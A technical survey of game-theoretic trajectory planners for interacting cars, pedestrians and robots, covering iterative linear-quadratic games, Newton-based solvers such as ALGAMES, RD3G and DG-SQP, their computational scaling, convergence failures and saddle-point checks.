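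A car's motion is nonlinear because it depends on the sine and cosine of the car's heading, and the cost of getting close to another car isn't quadratic because it rises too steeply at short range. The iterative linear-quadratic games algorithm, which Fridovich-Keil and colleagues introduced in 2019, therefore approximates the game around one trajectory using linear dynamics and quadratic costs, solves the approximation exactly, and uses the solution to find a better trajectory. It extends the iterative linear-quadratic regulator, a standard method for controlling a single robot. In the best-known example, two cars and a pedestrian have to cross each other's paths at an intersection.

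### One iteration

The planner starts with a guess at everyone's strategy, which can be as crude as setting all controls to zero. It then repeats the following steps:

1. **Roll out.** It simulates the full nonlinear dynamics under the current strategies, which gives a joint trajectory x̂(t) and controls ûᵢ(t).
2. **Linearize the dynamics.** Write δx for a small departure of the joint state from that trajectory and δuᵢ for a small change in agent i's controls. Then δx(t+1) ≈ A(t) δx(t) + Σⱼ Bⱼ(t) δuⱼ(t).
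3. **Approximate the costs.** For each agent i, it computes the first derivatives lᵢ and second derivatives Qᵢ of the cost with respect to the joint state, and the corresponding rᵢⱼ and Rᵢⱼ for agent j's controls.
4. **Solve the approximate game**, working backward from the last time step. The result is a rule for each agent, δuᵢ = −Pᵢ δx − αᵢ.
5. **Take a small step.** The new strategy is uᵢ = ûᵢ − Pᵢ δx − η αᵢ, with η between 0 and 1.
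6. **Stop** if the trajectory has barely changed.

In the rule, the matrix Pᵢ determines how agent i reacts to any departure from the trajectory, including departures by other agents. The vector αᵢ is the change agent i would make to its plan even if no agent departed from the trajectory. When the algorithm converges, every αᵢ is zero.

Step 5 is necessary because applying the full correction, η = 1, often makes the algorithm diverge. The new trajectory ends up so far from the old one that the approximations are no longer accurate. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that a small fixed step, such as η = 0.01, typically works.

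In the intersection example, the joint state has 14 numbers, with five for each car (two for position, plus heading, speed and front wheel angle) and four for the pedestrian. Each agent has two controls. The planning horizon is five seconds, divided into steps of 0.1 seconds, so T = 50.

### The coupled Riccati equations

Step 4 is where the agents respond to one another. Write agent i's value function as ½ δxᵀ Zᵢ δx + ζᵢᵀ δx plus a constant, and use a superscript + for quantities at the next time step, which the solver already knows because it works backward. Agent i chooses the control that minimizes its immediate cost plus its next value. Setting the derivative to zero gives two equations per agent:

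(Rᵢᵢ + Bᵢᵀ Zᵢ⁺ Bᵢ) Pᵢ + Bᵢᵀ Zᵢ⁺ Σⱼ Bⱼ Pⱼ = Bᵢᵀ Zᵢ⁺ A

(Rᵢᵢ + Bᵢᵀ Zᵢ⁺ Bᵢ) αᵢ + Bᵢᵀ Zᵢ⁺ Σⱼ Bⱼ αⱼ = Bᵢᵀ ζᵢ⁺ + rᵢᵢ

with j running over all agents except i. Every agent's equation contains the other agents' gains Pⱼ, so the solver stacks the equations into one linear system and solves for all agents together. It then updates the value functions. With F = A − Σⱼ Bⱼ Pⱼ and β = −Σⱼ Bⱼ αⱼ, where the sums now include agent i,

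Zᵢ = Qᵢ + Σⱼ Pⱼᵀ Rᵢⱼ Pⱼ + Fᵀ Zᵢ⁺ F

ζᵢ = lᵢ + Σⱼ Pⱼᵀ (Rᵢⱼ αⱼ − rᵢⱼ) + Fᵀ (ζᵢ⁺ + Zᵢ⁺ β)

These are the coupled Riccati equations. The matrix F describes how a departure develops once everyone has reacted to it. When the planner calculates the cost to a merging car of edging over, F already includes the braking of the car behind.

A one-step example shows how the cars' decisions are coupled. Suppose the gap between two cars is one metre too short, and either car can correct it. Each car minimizes a penalty equal to the square of the remaining error plus the square of its own correction. The corrections P₁ and P₂, in metres, then satisfy 2P₁ + P₂ = 1 and P₁ + 2P₂ = 1, so each car corrects a third of a metre and has a penalty of 2/9, or about 0.22. If each car planned as though the other would do nothing, each would correct half a metre and have a penalty of 0.25.

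The backward pass produces a single answer if the stacked system has a unique solution at every time step. Salizzoni, Hall and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Bridging Finite and Infinite-Horizon Nash Equilibria in Linear Quadratic Games*, note that this condition is also necessary for a unique feedback equilibrium, and that no known test on the game's dynamics and costs guarantees it in advance. A solver therefore has to check the condition at each step of the backward pass.

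### Cubic or quartic growth

Researchers usually describe this algorithm as cubic in the number of agents. We can check that by counting the multiplications in the equations above, treating the matrices as dense and ignoring constant factors. The count is our own, not a published result.

The stacked system has Nm rows, one for each control of each agent, so factoring its matrix takes about (Nm)³ multiplications. Solving for the gains takes another (Nm)² × Nn, because each gain matrix has a column for every number in the joint state. Both terms are cubic in N. The value update takes more computation. Each Zᵢ is an Nn × Nn matrix, so computing Fᵀ Zᵢ⁺ F takes about (Nn)³ multiplications, and the solver does this once for each of the N agents. The total is N(Nn)³ = N⁴n³, which is quartic in N.

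For the standard cars with n = 4 and m = 2, one time step takes:

| | Formula | 3 cars | 10 cars | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor the stacked matrix | (Nm)³ | 216 | 8,000 | 37× |
| Solve for the gains | (Nm)² × Nn | 432 | 16,000 | 37× |
| Update the value matrices | N(Nn)³ | 5,184 | 640,000 | 123× |

The value update is the largest part of the work even with three cars. Each car has its own dynamics, so A and the Bⱼ are mostly zeros, which a careful program can skip. This reduces the work, but the work still grows with the same power of N, because every car may react to every other and the gain matrices therefore have few zeros.

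Fridovich-Keil and colleagues report that this backward solve takes O(N³n³) operations per time step, where n is the size of the joint state. Here n is the size of one agent's state, so their formula becomes N³(Nn)³ = N⁶n³. This is a valid upper bound, since it exceeds the direct count, but it is not cubic in the number of cars, because each car at the intersection adds its own states to the joint state. It would be cubic only if the joint state stayed the same size as agents were added, as it might if several agents controlled one shared machine. The time for the value update would then grow only in proportion to N, and the time to factor the stacked matrix would grow as N³.

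Cubic growth is also correct in two other cases. If each agent's value matrix has its own processor core, the elapsed time grows like (Nn)³, although the total work is still quartic. An open-loop solver for separate cars doesn't compute reactions, so it can avoid the N large value matrices that make the work quartic for feedback strategies.

It matters less for small games than the table suggests. At a billion multiplications per second, the value updates for the 14-state intersection would take about 0.4 ms per iteration, but the measured time for a full iteration was just under 8 ms. Most of that time probably went into simulation, computing derivatives and overhead, which grow more slowly. For ten standard cars and T = 20, the updates alone would take about 13 ms per iteration, or nearly 0.4 seconds for thirty iterations.

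### The tests of 2019

Those timings come from a single thread on a 2017 laptop. Solving the intersection took under 0.25 seconds in total from a cold start, with all strategies initially set to zero. The solver was not given an order of passage. In its solution, one car pulls in front of the other, then slows and steers left to let the pedestrian cross.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also ran the algorithm on a small wheeled robot, a TurtleBot 2, which had to cross a room while two people walked through it. A motion-capture system tracked all three. The robot planned ten seconds ahead and replanned every 0.25 seconds. Each solve started from the previous solution and took less than 50 ms. At one point a person made an unexpected sharp turn, and the robot changed its path to keep its distance. This was a proof of concept with three agents. The planner assumed that the people also wanted to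 avoid a collision, which makes the robot less cautious than it should be if a person isn't paying attention.

Linear-quadratic approximation was fast by 2019 standards, and it made feedback solutions for three agents practical for robots. But three agents are too few to show how solving time grows as agents are added.

### Measured time against the number of agents

*PSN Game* (Qiu, Palafox and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of their player-selection paper, also plots the cubic growth in computing time mentioned above. With cubic growth, halving the number of players should cut computing time to 12.5% of the original. Across eight ways of choosing which agents to keep, solving for two agents instead of four took 11–13% of the full time, and solving for five instead of ten took 10–15%.

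The curve from Qiu and colleagues is good evidence for cubic growth, but they measured a different kind of solver, an interior-point method on an open-loop game in which agents move like points on a plane and control their acceleration directly. The curve is not evidence about the quartic term in the feedback recursion.

*Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly measures solve times for feedback strategies. Its simulations of human drivers use a version of the iterative linear-quadratic algorithm, which took 0.4, 1.9, 5.2 and 10.4 seconds for one, two, three and four vehicles. Going from two to four vehicles multiplies the time by 5.5, which implies growth of about the 2.5th power of the number of vehicles. This fits the estimate that lower-order operations still take most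 of the time at this size. With the same power, ten vehicles would take about 100 seconds, and longer if the quartic term becomes dominant.

The absolute times are much longer than those from 2019, despite newer hardware, but the two programs solve different problems. Khakpour and colleagues allow up to 100 iterations and use a more detailed cost, with terms for lane keeping, following distance, predicted conflicts and contact. They also need a simulator rather than a planner for a moving car, so their program only has to find a solution faster than the simulated events unfold.

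### Dependence on the starting guess

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tested how much the starting guess matters by simulating three people who want to swap places in a narrow hallway while staying a metre apart. They started the solver from 500 random sets of strategies. Almost all the solutions fell into three groups, each a plausible way of passing in which one or more people make room for the others. They replaced six starts that failed to converge, and five others produced odd trajectories in which people came within half a metre of each other.

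A robot may compute one of the three solutions while the people in the hallway settle on another. *Evolutionary Algorithms for Computing Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games* (2026) develops evolutionary search instead, partly because linearization is local. Evolutionary methods search more widely but may not be fast enough for a robot.

Convergence also depends on the step size, which is hard to choose when agents' costs conflict. Khakpour and colleagues accept a step only if it doesn't raise the sum of all agents' costs. This stabilizes the solver, but it can also reject a step towards a Nash equilibrium, which doesn't generally minimize that sum. If no step passes, their program penalizes control changes more heavily and solves the approximate game again. Some runs still stall or diverge.

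*An Iterative Quadratic Method for General-Sum Differential Games with Feedback Linearizable Dynamics* (Fridovich-Keil, Rubies-Royo and Tomlin, 2019) allows larger steps by changing coordinates. A simple car model is nonlinear in heading and speed, but it becomes exactly linear in position and velocity if the planner chooses suitable artificial controls and converts them back into steering and acceleration. Step 2 then introduces no error, however far the new trajectory is from the old one. In three traffic scenarios, the new method converged more often and more quickly. But the conversion divides by speed, so it fails when a car stops, and the planner needs an extra penalty to keep speeds away from zero. This is a drawback at an intersection, where cars often have to stop to yield.

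### Penalties instead of constraints

The basic algorithm has no hard constraints. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues discourage collisions with a penalty of (d − distance)², applied only when two agents are closer than d. With d = 1 metre, the penalty before weighting is 0.01 when the agents are 10 cm too close and 0.25 when they are 50 cm too close. Because the penalty for the first few centimetres is so small, an agent that gains anything by passing closer than d will usually do so by a few centimetres.

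A designer can raise the weight, but a steep penalty is harder to approximate with a quadratic. In simulations by Khakpour and colleagues, 43% of the tightest conflicts ended in a collision when the parameters were fitted to recorded traffic. They removed all of these collisions by adjusting the conflict and steering weights and using a much stiffer barrier around each vehicle, but the stiffer barrier needs more solver iterations. The recordings could not have supplied the right conflict weight, because real drivers seldom came close enough for that term to matter.

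### When a converged solution is not an equilibrium

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues point out that a converged solution is an exact equilibrium only of the approximate game around the final trajectory, so it need not be a local Nash equilibrium of the original game. With one agent, an error in the second-order terms Z can slow the solver down but doesn't change where it stops. With several agents, such an error can change the stopping point, because in the Riccati equations the gains Pⱼ depend on Z and also enter every other agent's first-order terms ζᵢ. For example, if the predicted braking of the car behind is wrong, the solver finds the merging car's best plan against the wrong reaction.

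The error comes from approximating a nonlinear game, not from the linear-quadratic theory. For linear-quadratic games with random noise and no final time, *Policy Iteration for Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (2026) uses a procedure that updates one agent's gains at a time, and proves that the points where it stops are exactly the stabilizing linear feedback equilibria.

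A planner can check afterwards whether its solution is close to an equilibrium. For each vehicle in turn, Khakpour and colleagues hold the other vehicles' controls fixed and use an ordinary optimizer to search for a better plan. They report that their solutions are approximate equilibria. This check is useful, but it fixes the other vehicles' controls rather than their feedback rules, so it tests for an open-loop equilibrium and leaves out the reactions that a feedback solver is meant to capture.

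### Longer horizons and more equilibria

A receding-horizon planner uses only the start of each plan, so the first control should ideally depend little on where the horizon ends. In a linear-quadratic problem with one agent, this dependence fades as T grows, because the backward recursion converges to the same rule whatever the final cost. Salizzoni and colleagues show that with several agents, the recursion can converge, but it can also cycle through a repeating series of rules or keep changing without a pattern. In one example with three equilibria, they tried a million combinations of final costs, and the recursion ended at one of two equilibria depending on the combination. A designer who chooses the final cost for convenience may therefore also be choosing which equilibrium the planner reaches.

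The number of equilibria can grow exponentially with the number of agents, even in very simple games. In *Characterization and Computation of Feedback Nash Equilibria*, Cavalagli, Bemporad and Zanon (2026) study games with no final time whose state is a single number that all N agents act on. Such a game has at most 2ᴺ − 1 linear feedback equilibria, which is 7 for three agents and 1,023 for ten. Their algorithm finds all of them by checking 2ᴺ combinations of signs. If all agents weigh their costs in the same way, only the number of agents using each of two rules matters, which leaves N − 1 cases to solve, plus the case where every agent uses the same rule. Games with larger states can have infinitely many equilibria, as a four-player example in *On finite-horizon approximation of an infinite-horizon feedback Nash equilibrium* (2025) shows. Listing the equilibria and choosing among them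 is therefore much harder than computing one in polynomial time.

### Feedback solvers for crowded scenes

*A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same backward recursion but adds a cost for departing from a reference policy, much as Diplodocus does in Diplomacy. The added cost grows as an agent gets closer to an obstacle or another agent. It also strengthens the diagonal blocks of the stacked matrix, which helps keep each agent's problem well behaved. Liu and colleagues still have to assume that the whole stacked system has a unique solution.

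They tested the method with up to 20 agents swapping positions, far more than in 2019. Over 50 trials, they report 4 collisions for their feedback solver, 15 for an open-loop game solver and 12 for a planner that forecasts constant velocities. With two agents, none of the three had collisions. However, the feedback solver's average trajectory error rose from 0.13 with two agents to 18.63 with 20, so being able to run the algorithm with 20 agents does not mean it solves that game well.

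The clearest test of what the coupling adds for human traffic comes from Khakpour and colleagues, who compared their game with a version that uses the same cost functions but in which each vehicle plans alone against fixed forecasts. In cross-validation on recorded intersections, the game's average position error was 0.33 metres lower. On a separate set of 96 vehicles, with only their routes known, the game's error was 7.42 metres. The improvement is statistically significant but small, and most of the remaining error must have other causes, such as not knowing how fast a particular driver wants to go.

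## Newton solvers for constrained games: highway merging with two to eight cars

The linear-quadratic method computes how each car would react to the others, but it can only discourage collisions with a penalty. Newton solvers can enforce a minimum distance between cars as a hard constraint, though they compute open-loop plans, which contain no reactions. The best-known Newton solver is ALGAMES, by Le Cleac'h and colleagues, and its main test is a car merging from a ramp onto a highway.

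### One system of equations for all agents

An agent that minimizes a cost without constraints has reached a minimum only if every derivative of the cost is zero. With constraints, the same condition applies to the Lagrangian, which is the cost plus each constraint times a number called its multiplier. The multiplier measures how much the agent's cost would fall if the constraint were slightly looser.

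Let X be the states of all N agents at all T time steps, and U all their controls. Write the dynamics as D(X, U) = 0, and the limits on collisions and road edges as C(X, U) ≤ 0. The Lagrangian that ALGAMES uses for agent i is

Lᵢ = Jᵢ + μᵢᵀD + λᵀC + ½ Σₖ ρₖCₖ²

μᵢ holds agent i's multipliers for the dynamics, and λ holds multipliers for the other constraints, which all agents share. The last term is a penalty with weights ρₖ. It omits any constraint that the plans satisfy with a margin and whose multiplier is zero.

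If agent i can't improve its plan by a small change, the derivatives of Lᵢ are zero. ALGAMES requires this of every agent at once:

∂Lᵢ/∂X = 0 and ∂Lᵢ/∂Uᵢ = 0 for every agent i, and D(X, U) = 0

These are the optimality conditions of N separate problems, stacked into one system. The merging car's equations contain only its own cost, so solving the system is different from minimizing the sum of all costs.

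### Newton steps and a price for collisions

Collect the left-hand sides of all these equations in a vector G(y), where y = (X, U, μ). A solution is a root of G, and ALGAMES looks for one as follows:

1. It simulates every car with all controls at zero, and sets all multipliers to zero. This is the starting guess.
2. It computes the matrix H of derivatives of G and solves the linear system H δy = −G. If G were linear, moving y by δy would solve the whole problem.
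3. It moves y by α δy, starting with α = 1 and shrinking α until the total error in G falls by enough. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until G is close to zero.
4. It updates the price of each inequality constraint, λₖ ← max(0, λₖ + ρₖCₖ), multiplies the penalty weights by 10, and returns to step 2 unless the plans already satisfy the constraints.

The update in step 4 removes the main weakness of pure penalties, which is their need for very large weights. Suppose a car lowers its objective by 2 units for every metre it intrudes into another car's safety zone, and the penalty weight is 10. The car chooses the intrusion v that minimizes −2v + λv + 5v², which is v = (2 − λ)/10. With λ = 0, it intrudes by 20 cm. Reducing that to 1 mm with the penalty alone would take a weight of 2,000, and such large weights make the equations hard to solve accurately. ALGAMES instead raises λ to 0 + 10 × 0.2 = 2,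 and in the next round the intrusion is zero. In a real merge, the gain from intruding isn't constant, so λ takes several rounds to settle.

The solver gives both cars in a pair the same Lagrange multiplier for their collision constraint. If each car had its own multiplier, every active collision constraint would add two unknowns but only one equation, and the game would have a continuous family of equilibria. Le Cleac'h and colleagues explored such a family around a three-car solution with 17 active constraints. They found 17 independent directions in which the solution could move. Two of these accounted for most of the change in the cars' paths, and both favoured one car at the expense of the others. An equilibrium with equal multipliers is called a normalized equilibrium. Choosing it is a reasonable convention for a planner, but human drivers may not follow it.

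### Counting the unknowns

In ALGAMES, each agent's problem includes the whole joint trajectory, so each agent carries multipliers for everyone's dynamics. For the standard cars with n = 4, m = 2 and T = 20, this adds up quickly:

| | Formula | 3 cars | 10 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| States and controls | TN(n + m) | 360 | 1,200 |
| Multipliers, if each car carries everyone's dynamics | TN²n | 720 | 8,000 |
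| **Total** | | **1,080** | **9,200** |
| Multipliers, if each car carries only its own dynamics | TNn | 240 | 800 |
| **Total** | | **600** | **2,000** |

When cars have separate dynamics, a solver can drop each car's multipliers for the other cars' dynamics without changing the solutions. In an open-loop game, the merging car takes the other cars' controls as given, which fixes their states too, so these multipliers never enter the equations that determine its own plan. With ten cars, dropping them removes 7,200 of the 9,200 unknowns. The multipliers are necessary only when one agent's controls directly affect another agent's state, for example when two robots carry the same load.

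Le Cleac'h and colleagues report that the computation in a Newton step is proportional to T(Nn + Nm)³, so it grows linearly with the horizon T and cubically with the number of cars N. The growth in T is only linear because each time step directly affects only the next, which makes H sparse. With 20 steps, at least 85% of its entries are zero.

Cubic growth in N also depends on sparsity within each time step. If each car's problem includes only its own dynamics, there are 30 unknowns per step for three cars and 100 for ten, and the cube of that number grows 37-fold. If each car's problem includes every car's dynamics, there are 54 unknowns per step for three cars and 460 for ten. A solver that treated this block as full of nonzero entries would then do about 620 times as much work for ten cars as for three. The size of each agent matters just as much as the number of agents. A quadrotor with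 12 states and 4 controls has 28 unknowns per step where a car has 10, so replacing the cars with quadrotors takes about as much work as having 2.8 times as many cars.

### Times for two, three and four agents

Le Cleac'h and colleagues timed ALGAMES and the iterative linear-quadratic algorithm on a merge and on an intersection with a pedestrian crossing. They ran each case 100 times with a five-second horizon, and both solvers had to bring constraint violations below 0.001. The mean times in milliseconds were:

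| Agents | Merge, ALGAMES | Merge, linear-quadratic | Intersection, ALGAMES | Intersection, linear-quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 104 | 50 | 752 |
| 3 | 89 | 197 | 116 | 362 |
| 4 | 860 | 705 | 509 | 1,905 |

ALGAMES was faster in every case except the four-car merge. The linear-quadratic algorithm took longer with two agents at the intersection than with three because of how its collision penalty was set. With two and four agents, Le Cleac'h and colleagues had to make the penalty ten times as heavy to reach the threshold, which slowed convergence. ALGAMES used the same settings throughout.

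In 1,000 three-car merges with slightly different starting positions, speeds and headings, ALGAMES averaged 110 ms and 9 iterations, while the linear-quadratic algorithm averaged 350 ms and 41 iterations. ALGAMES took longer per iteration, about 12 ms compared with 9 ms, but was faster overall because it needed fewer iterations. Both converged in more than 99% of runs. In a separate comparison, ALGAMES was 4 to 10 times faster than iterated best response, in which agents take turns improving their plans.

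Solve time does not fit a cubic law in N. Under a cubic law, going from two agents to three would multiply the time by 3.4, but the measured factor was only 2.3 in both scenes. Going from three to four would multiply it by 2.4, but the measured factor was 9.7 for the merge and 4.4 for the intersection.

One reason is that the cubic law describes a single Newton step. Le Cleac'h and colleagues argue that the number of steps doesn't depend on the size of the problem if the starting guess is close to a solution, but in a crowded merge it often isn't. If the guess sets all controls to zero, a fast car at the back may drive straight through the car in front. In the failed runs they examined, the solver typically got stuck with cars overlapping. They suspect that the road edges caused this, because separating the cars would first have pushed them off the road. A fourth car on the same stretch leaves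 even less room. The standard deviation of the solve times was 251 ms for four cars and 14 ms for three, as we'd expect if some four-car runs needed many more steps than others.

The intersection times with four agents had a standard deviation of only 33 ms, so the solver's steps themselves may have become slower there. If the solver treated each time step's block as full, the time should grow by a factor of 4.3 from three agents to four, close to the measured 4.4. But it should also grow by a factor of 7.2 from two to three, which is much more than measured. We therefore can't tell from the published times whether the steps became slower.

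A later benchmark suggests that the jump belongs to that particular merge and not to ALGAMES. Zhang and Tsiotras (2024), in *Residual Descent Differential Dynamic Game (RD3G)*, timed three solvers on merges with up to eight cars, random starting states and a horizon of 20 steps. The only inequality constraints in their game are between cars. The mean times over converged runs, in milliseconds, were:

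| Cars | ALGAMES | Linear-quadratic | RD3G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48 | 324 | 18 |
| 3 | 95 | 505 | 29 |
| 4 | 198 | 657 | 83 |
| 5 | 366 | 829 | 137 |
| 6 | 653 | 1,037 | 226 |
| 7 | 1,103 | 2,253 | 339 |
| 8 | 1,833 | did not converge | 430 |

ALGAMES takes 2.1 times as long to solve the merging problem with four cars as with three, and 38 times as long with eight as with two. If solve time grew cubically over the whole range, the second ratio would be 64. The growth is smooth, and it is roughly cubic from four cars up.

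These averages leave out failed runs, so they make all three solvers look better than they are. With three cars, RD3G converged in 91% of runs and the linear-quadratic algorithm in only 37%. The same algorithm had converged in 99.7% of the three-car merges tested by Le Cleac'h and colleagues, but the starting positions in those tests varied by only a metre around a fixed layout. Convergence rates from different papers therefore reflect the test scenes as much as the solvers.

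### Leaving out constraints that don't bind

RD3G, the fastest solver in the table, saves time by leaving out the multipliers of constraints that don't bind, which would be zero anyway. At each iteration, it assigns multipliers only to the collision constraints that are violated or exactly met. The rest get a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that rises without limit as two cars approach the minimum distance. The barrier adds no unknowns and keeps the next step from violating those constraints.

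In RD3G, each car has its own multiplier for a shared constraint. With eight cars, 20 time steps and one constraint per pair of cars at each step, a full system would have 8 × 7 × 20 = 1,120 collision multipliers and 1,600 other unknowns. If only a tenth of the constraints are active, keeping only their multipliers reduces the total from 2,720 unknowns to 1,712. The estimated work, which scales with the cube of that total, falls to about a quarter.

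Zhang and Tsiotras describe the resulting size as linear in N. That holds only if each car interacts with a few others for a small part of the horizon. In a dense jam, where every car is close to several others throughout, many more constraints stay in the system, so the saving is smaller.

### Merging without freezing

Le Cleac'h and colleagues tested whether the game solver's extra computation produces better merges than predict-then-plan. In their simulated highway scenario, three cars drive with gaps too tight for a fourth, and the car on the ramp should end up in second or third place. In the predict-then-plan baseline, each car predicts that the others will keep a constant velocity and plans accordingly. Both planners replanned continuously through six-second simulations from 100 random starts.

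With the baseline, the merging car froze in 85% of the runs. It found no safe path, slowed down and waited for all three cars to pass. With ALGAMES, the merging car took second or third place in 96% of the runs, gradually adjusting its speed while the others made room.

This is a large difference, but part of it comes from the design of the test. A constant-velocity forecast is about the weakest predictor available, and a planner whose forecasts allowed for drivers sometimes yielding would probably freeze less. The other cars in the ALGAMES runs also seem to have followed the game's solution, so they made room as predicted. The result shows how well traffic merges when everyone plans this way, but not how often a single ALGAMES car would succeed among drivers who are unwilling to yield or who settle on a different equilibrium about who goes first.

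Le Cleac'h and colleagues tested one case in which another agent ignored the game. A car at an intersection overestimated how fast a pedestrian wanted to walk, and the pedestrian crossed in a straight line at constant speed whatever the car did. The car first planned to drive through just behind the pedestrian without slowing. As it kept replanning from the pedestrian's actual position, it braked hard and moved to the side of its lane, even though it never corrected its estimate. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single demonstration and depends on replanning quickly.

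ALGAMES usually replans quickly. In three-car merges, it updated its plan in 14 ms on average, with a standard deviation of 72 ms. A standard deviation five times the mean implies that most updates were very fast but a few took far longer. For a car in traffic, those few matter more than the average, since they may have exceeded the 100 ms that a planner might have.

Racing gives a cleaner comparison because only one car uses the game planner. Zhang and Tsiotras simulated 200 two-car races between RD3G and a controller that had the same cost function but ignored interaction. When RD3G drove the slower car and started in front, it won 72% of the races by blocking the faster car. When it drove the faster car and started behind, it won 96%. If both cars had used the same planner, these two win rates would add up to 100%, because either the slower car or the faster car wins each race. Anticipating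 the other car's response clearly helped RD3G, at least when the two cars started close together.

### When two cars are already hard

Solvers can also fail on a race track for reasons unrelated to the number of agents. *A Sequential Quadratic Programming Approach to the Solution of Open-Loop Generalized Nash Equilibria* (Zhu and Borrelli, 2022) presents a solver called DG-SQP. At each iteration, it solves one quadratic program (an optimization problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints) for all agents' controls together. This program includes a linear version of every constraint, whereas ALGAMES allows steps that violate the constraints and corrects the violations later through Lagrange multipliers.

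A quadratic program needs a symmetric matrix of second derivatives, and a game generally doesn't have one. For example, the merging car's steering may strongly affect the car behind, which has little effect on the merging car in return. DG-SQP uses a nearby symmetric matrix instead, which makes each step easier to compute but slows convergence near the solution.

The solver also has to decide how far to move at each step, although there is no single objective that should decrease. DG-SQP measures progress by the remaining error in the optimality conditions plus the constraint violations, and it allows this measure to get worse for a few steps before requiring an improvement. In a later ablation with 100 starts, 94 runs converged with this allowance and 35 without it.

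On the three-car merge, DG-SQP and ALGAMES had similar success rates, 99.3% and 99.5%. On a winding track with two cars, DG-SQP converged in 814 of 1,000 runs and ALGAMES in 618. For a 90-degree turn, extending the planning horizon from 10 to 25 steps reduced DG-SQP's successes from 200 to 172 out of 200, and those of ALGAMES from 198 to 142. When DG-SQP failed, most of the plans it returned still kept the cars apart and on the track, while most of those from ALGAMES did not. Zhu and Borrelli wrote their own version of ALGAMES for these tests, so a better-tuned one might do somewhat better.

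How a game is formulated can matter more than which solver is used. Racing planners often measure a car's position along the track and its distance from the centre line, but these coordinates break down near the centre of a tight bend. Zhu and Borrelli (2024), in *A Sequential Quadratic Programming Approach … for Autonomous Racing*, report that DG-SQP solved only about 1% of 500 two-car games with 25 steps in these coordinates. With an approximation that avoids the breakdown, it solved over 85%. It succeeded about six times as often as PATH, a widely used general solver for equilibrium conditions. On a hairpin from a Formula 1 circuit, it solved 77 of 100 two-car games, but some solutions took up to two minutes. Slow Python code accounts for part of that time, though Zhu and Borrelli doubt that a faster language alone would allow these long-horizon games to be solved in real time.

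### Saddle points

All the solvers described so far stop when the first derivatives are zero, which doesn't guarantee that every agent has reached a minimum. Suppose the merging car is y car lengths ahead of a car in the target lane, and the merging car's cost is (y² − 1)². Its best positions are one length ahead and one length behind. Driving alongside, at y = 0, is the worst position between those two, but the slope is also zero there because a small move forward or back barely lowers the cost.

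Newton's method can converge to that point. At y = 0.2, the slope is −0.77 and the second derivative is −3.52. The Newton step is minus the slope divided by the second derivative, or −0.22, which moves the car from 0.2 to −0.02. The next steps converge to y = 0. The method solves for any point where the slope is zero, and where the curvature is negative, the nearest such point is a maximum.

In a full game, an agent's plan has over a hundred variables, and a saddle point may be a minimum in nearly all directions and a maximum in only one or two.

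A second-order check detects this by examining the curvature of each agent's Lagrangian in every direction that its constraints allow. To avoid testing each direction separately, Zhang and Tsiotras use a theorem about the agent's KKT matrix, which combines its second derivatives with the derivatives of its active constraints. The agent is at a strict local minimum if the matrix has exactly one positive eigenvalue per state or control variable, one negative eigenvalue per active constraint, and no zero eigenvalue. A standard car with ten active collision constraints has 120 variables and 90 constraints in total, so its matrix should have 120 positive eigenvalues, 90 negative and none equal to zero. The solver can count these without computing the eigenvalues, by factoring the matrix as LDLᵀ, where D is diagonal, and counting the signs in D.

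The check applies to one agent at a time, with the others' plans fixed, as the definition of a Nash equilibrium requires. Passing it guarantees a strict local equilibrium. A point that fails only because the curvature is exactly zero in some direction might still be an equilibrium.

### Constrained Potential Surgery

It is better to avoid saddle points than to reject them with a check afterward. *Game-Theoretic Control with Constrained Potential Surgery* (Zhang and Tsiotras, September 2026) presents a solver that changes the Newton step to avoid them. In the merging example, this means dividing by the absolute value of the second derivative. The step from y = 0.2 is then +0.22 instead of −0.22, and the car moves to 0.42, then to 1.14 and 1.02, and settles one length ahead.

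When the game has many variables, the solver splits its matrix of second derivatives into a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part A. A captures the conflict between agents, where a change affects two agents' incentives in opposite ways. The solver factors S as LDLᵀ, makes every entry of D positive, multiplies the factors back together, and adds A unchanged. The factorization takes about 1/27 as much arithmetic as a full eigenvalue calculation, so the correction adds little to the run time.

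The correction doesn't keep the solver away from every saddle point. Zhang and Tsiotras prove that the corrected steps move away from a saddle point if its negative curvature is large enough compared with A. In a strongly adversarial game, A may dominate, and the solver can then still settle on a saddle point, much as spinning keeps a top upright when it would otherwise fall.

The other main change is that Constrained Potential Surgery handles constraints with an interior-point method. It replaces each constraint C ≤ 0 with an equation C + s = 0, where s is a new positive variable, and requires the product of s and the constraint's multiplier to equal a small number τ. It then reduces τ towards zero. Because s can stay positive while the equation is still unsatisfied, the solver can start with cars that overlap and treat the overlap as one more error to reduce. This addresses the kind of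 starting guess on which ALGAMES got stuck.

Zhang and Tsiotras tested it on 100 random merges for each number of cars from two to eight, and report that it is more than four times faster than RD3G. The cars in this benchmark have five states instead of four, so we can't just divide the earlier times by four. If the same ratio held, the 430 ms for eight cars would fall to about 110 ms, close to the 100 ms available to a planner that replans ten times a second.

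### Why fewer runs succeed as cars are added

A larger game takes longer to solve and is also more likely to give no usable answer. Zhang and Tsiotras measure the convergence rate, which is the share of runs that satisfy the first-order conditions, and the optimality rate, which is the share of converged runs that also pass the second-order check. Both rates fall as cars are added, with or without the correction.

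The merging example helps explain the fall in optimality. An encounter between two cars has three points with zero slope (ahead, behind and alongside), and two of them are minima. Three separate encounters have 27 combinations, of which only 8 are minima in every encounter. Saddle points can therefore multiply exponentially while the number of variables grows only in proportion to N. These fractions don't predict success rates, because the encounters among the 28 pairs formed by eight cars aren't independent and a solver doesn't pick among the combinations at random. A single agent in a bad position is also enough to invalidate the whole solution.

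Convergence falls for a related reason. Newton's method works reliably only from a guess near a solution, and such a guess is harder to produce with more cars in tight gaps. The correction makes convergence slightly less frequent, because some runs that would have ended at a saddle point now fail to converge. Zhang and Tsiotras consider this worthwhile because the total number of valid solutions goes up. For a planner it clearly is, since a car can fall back on a safe manoeuvre when it detects that the solver has failed.

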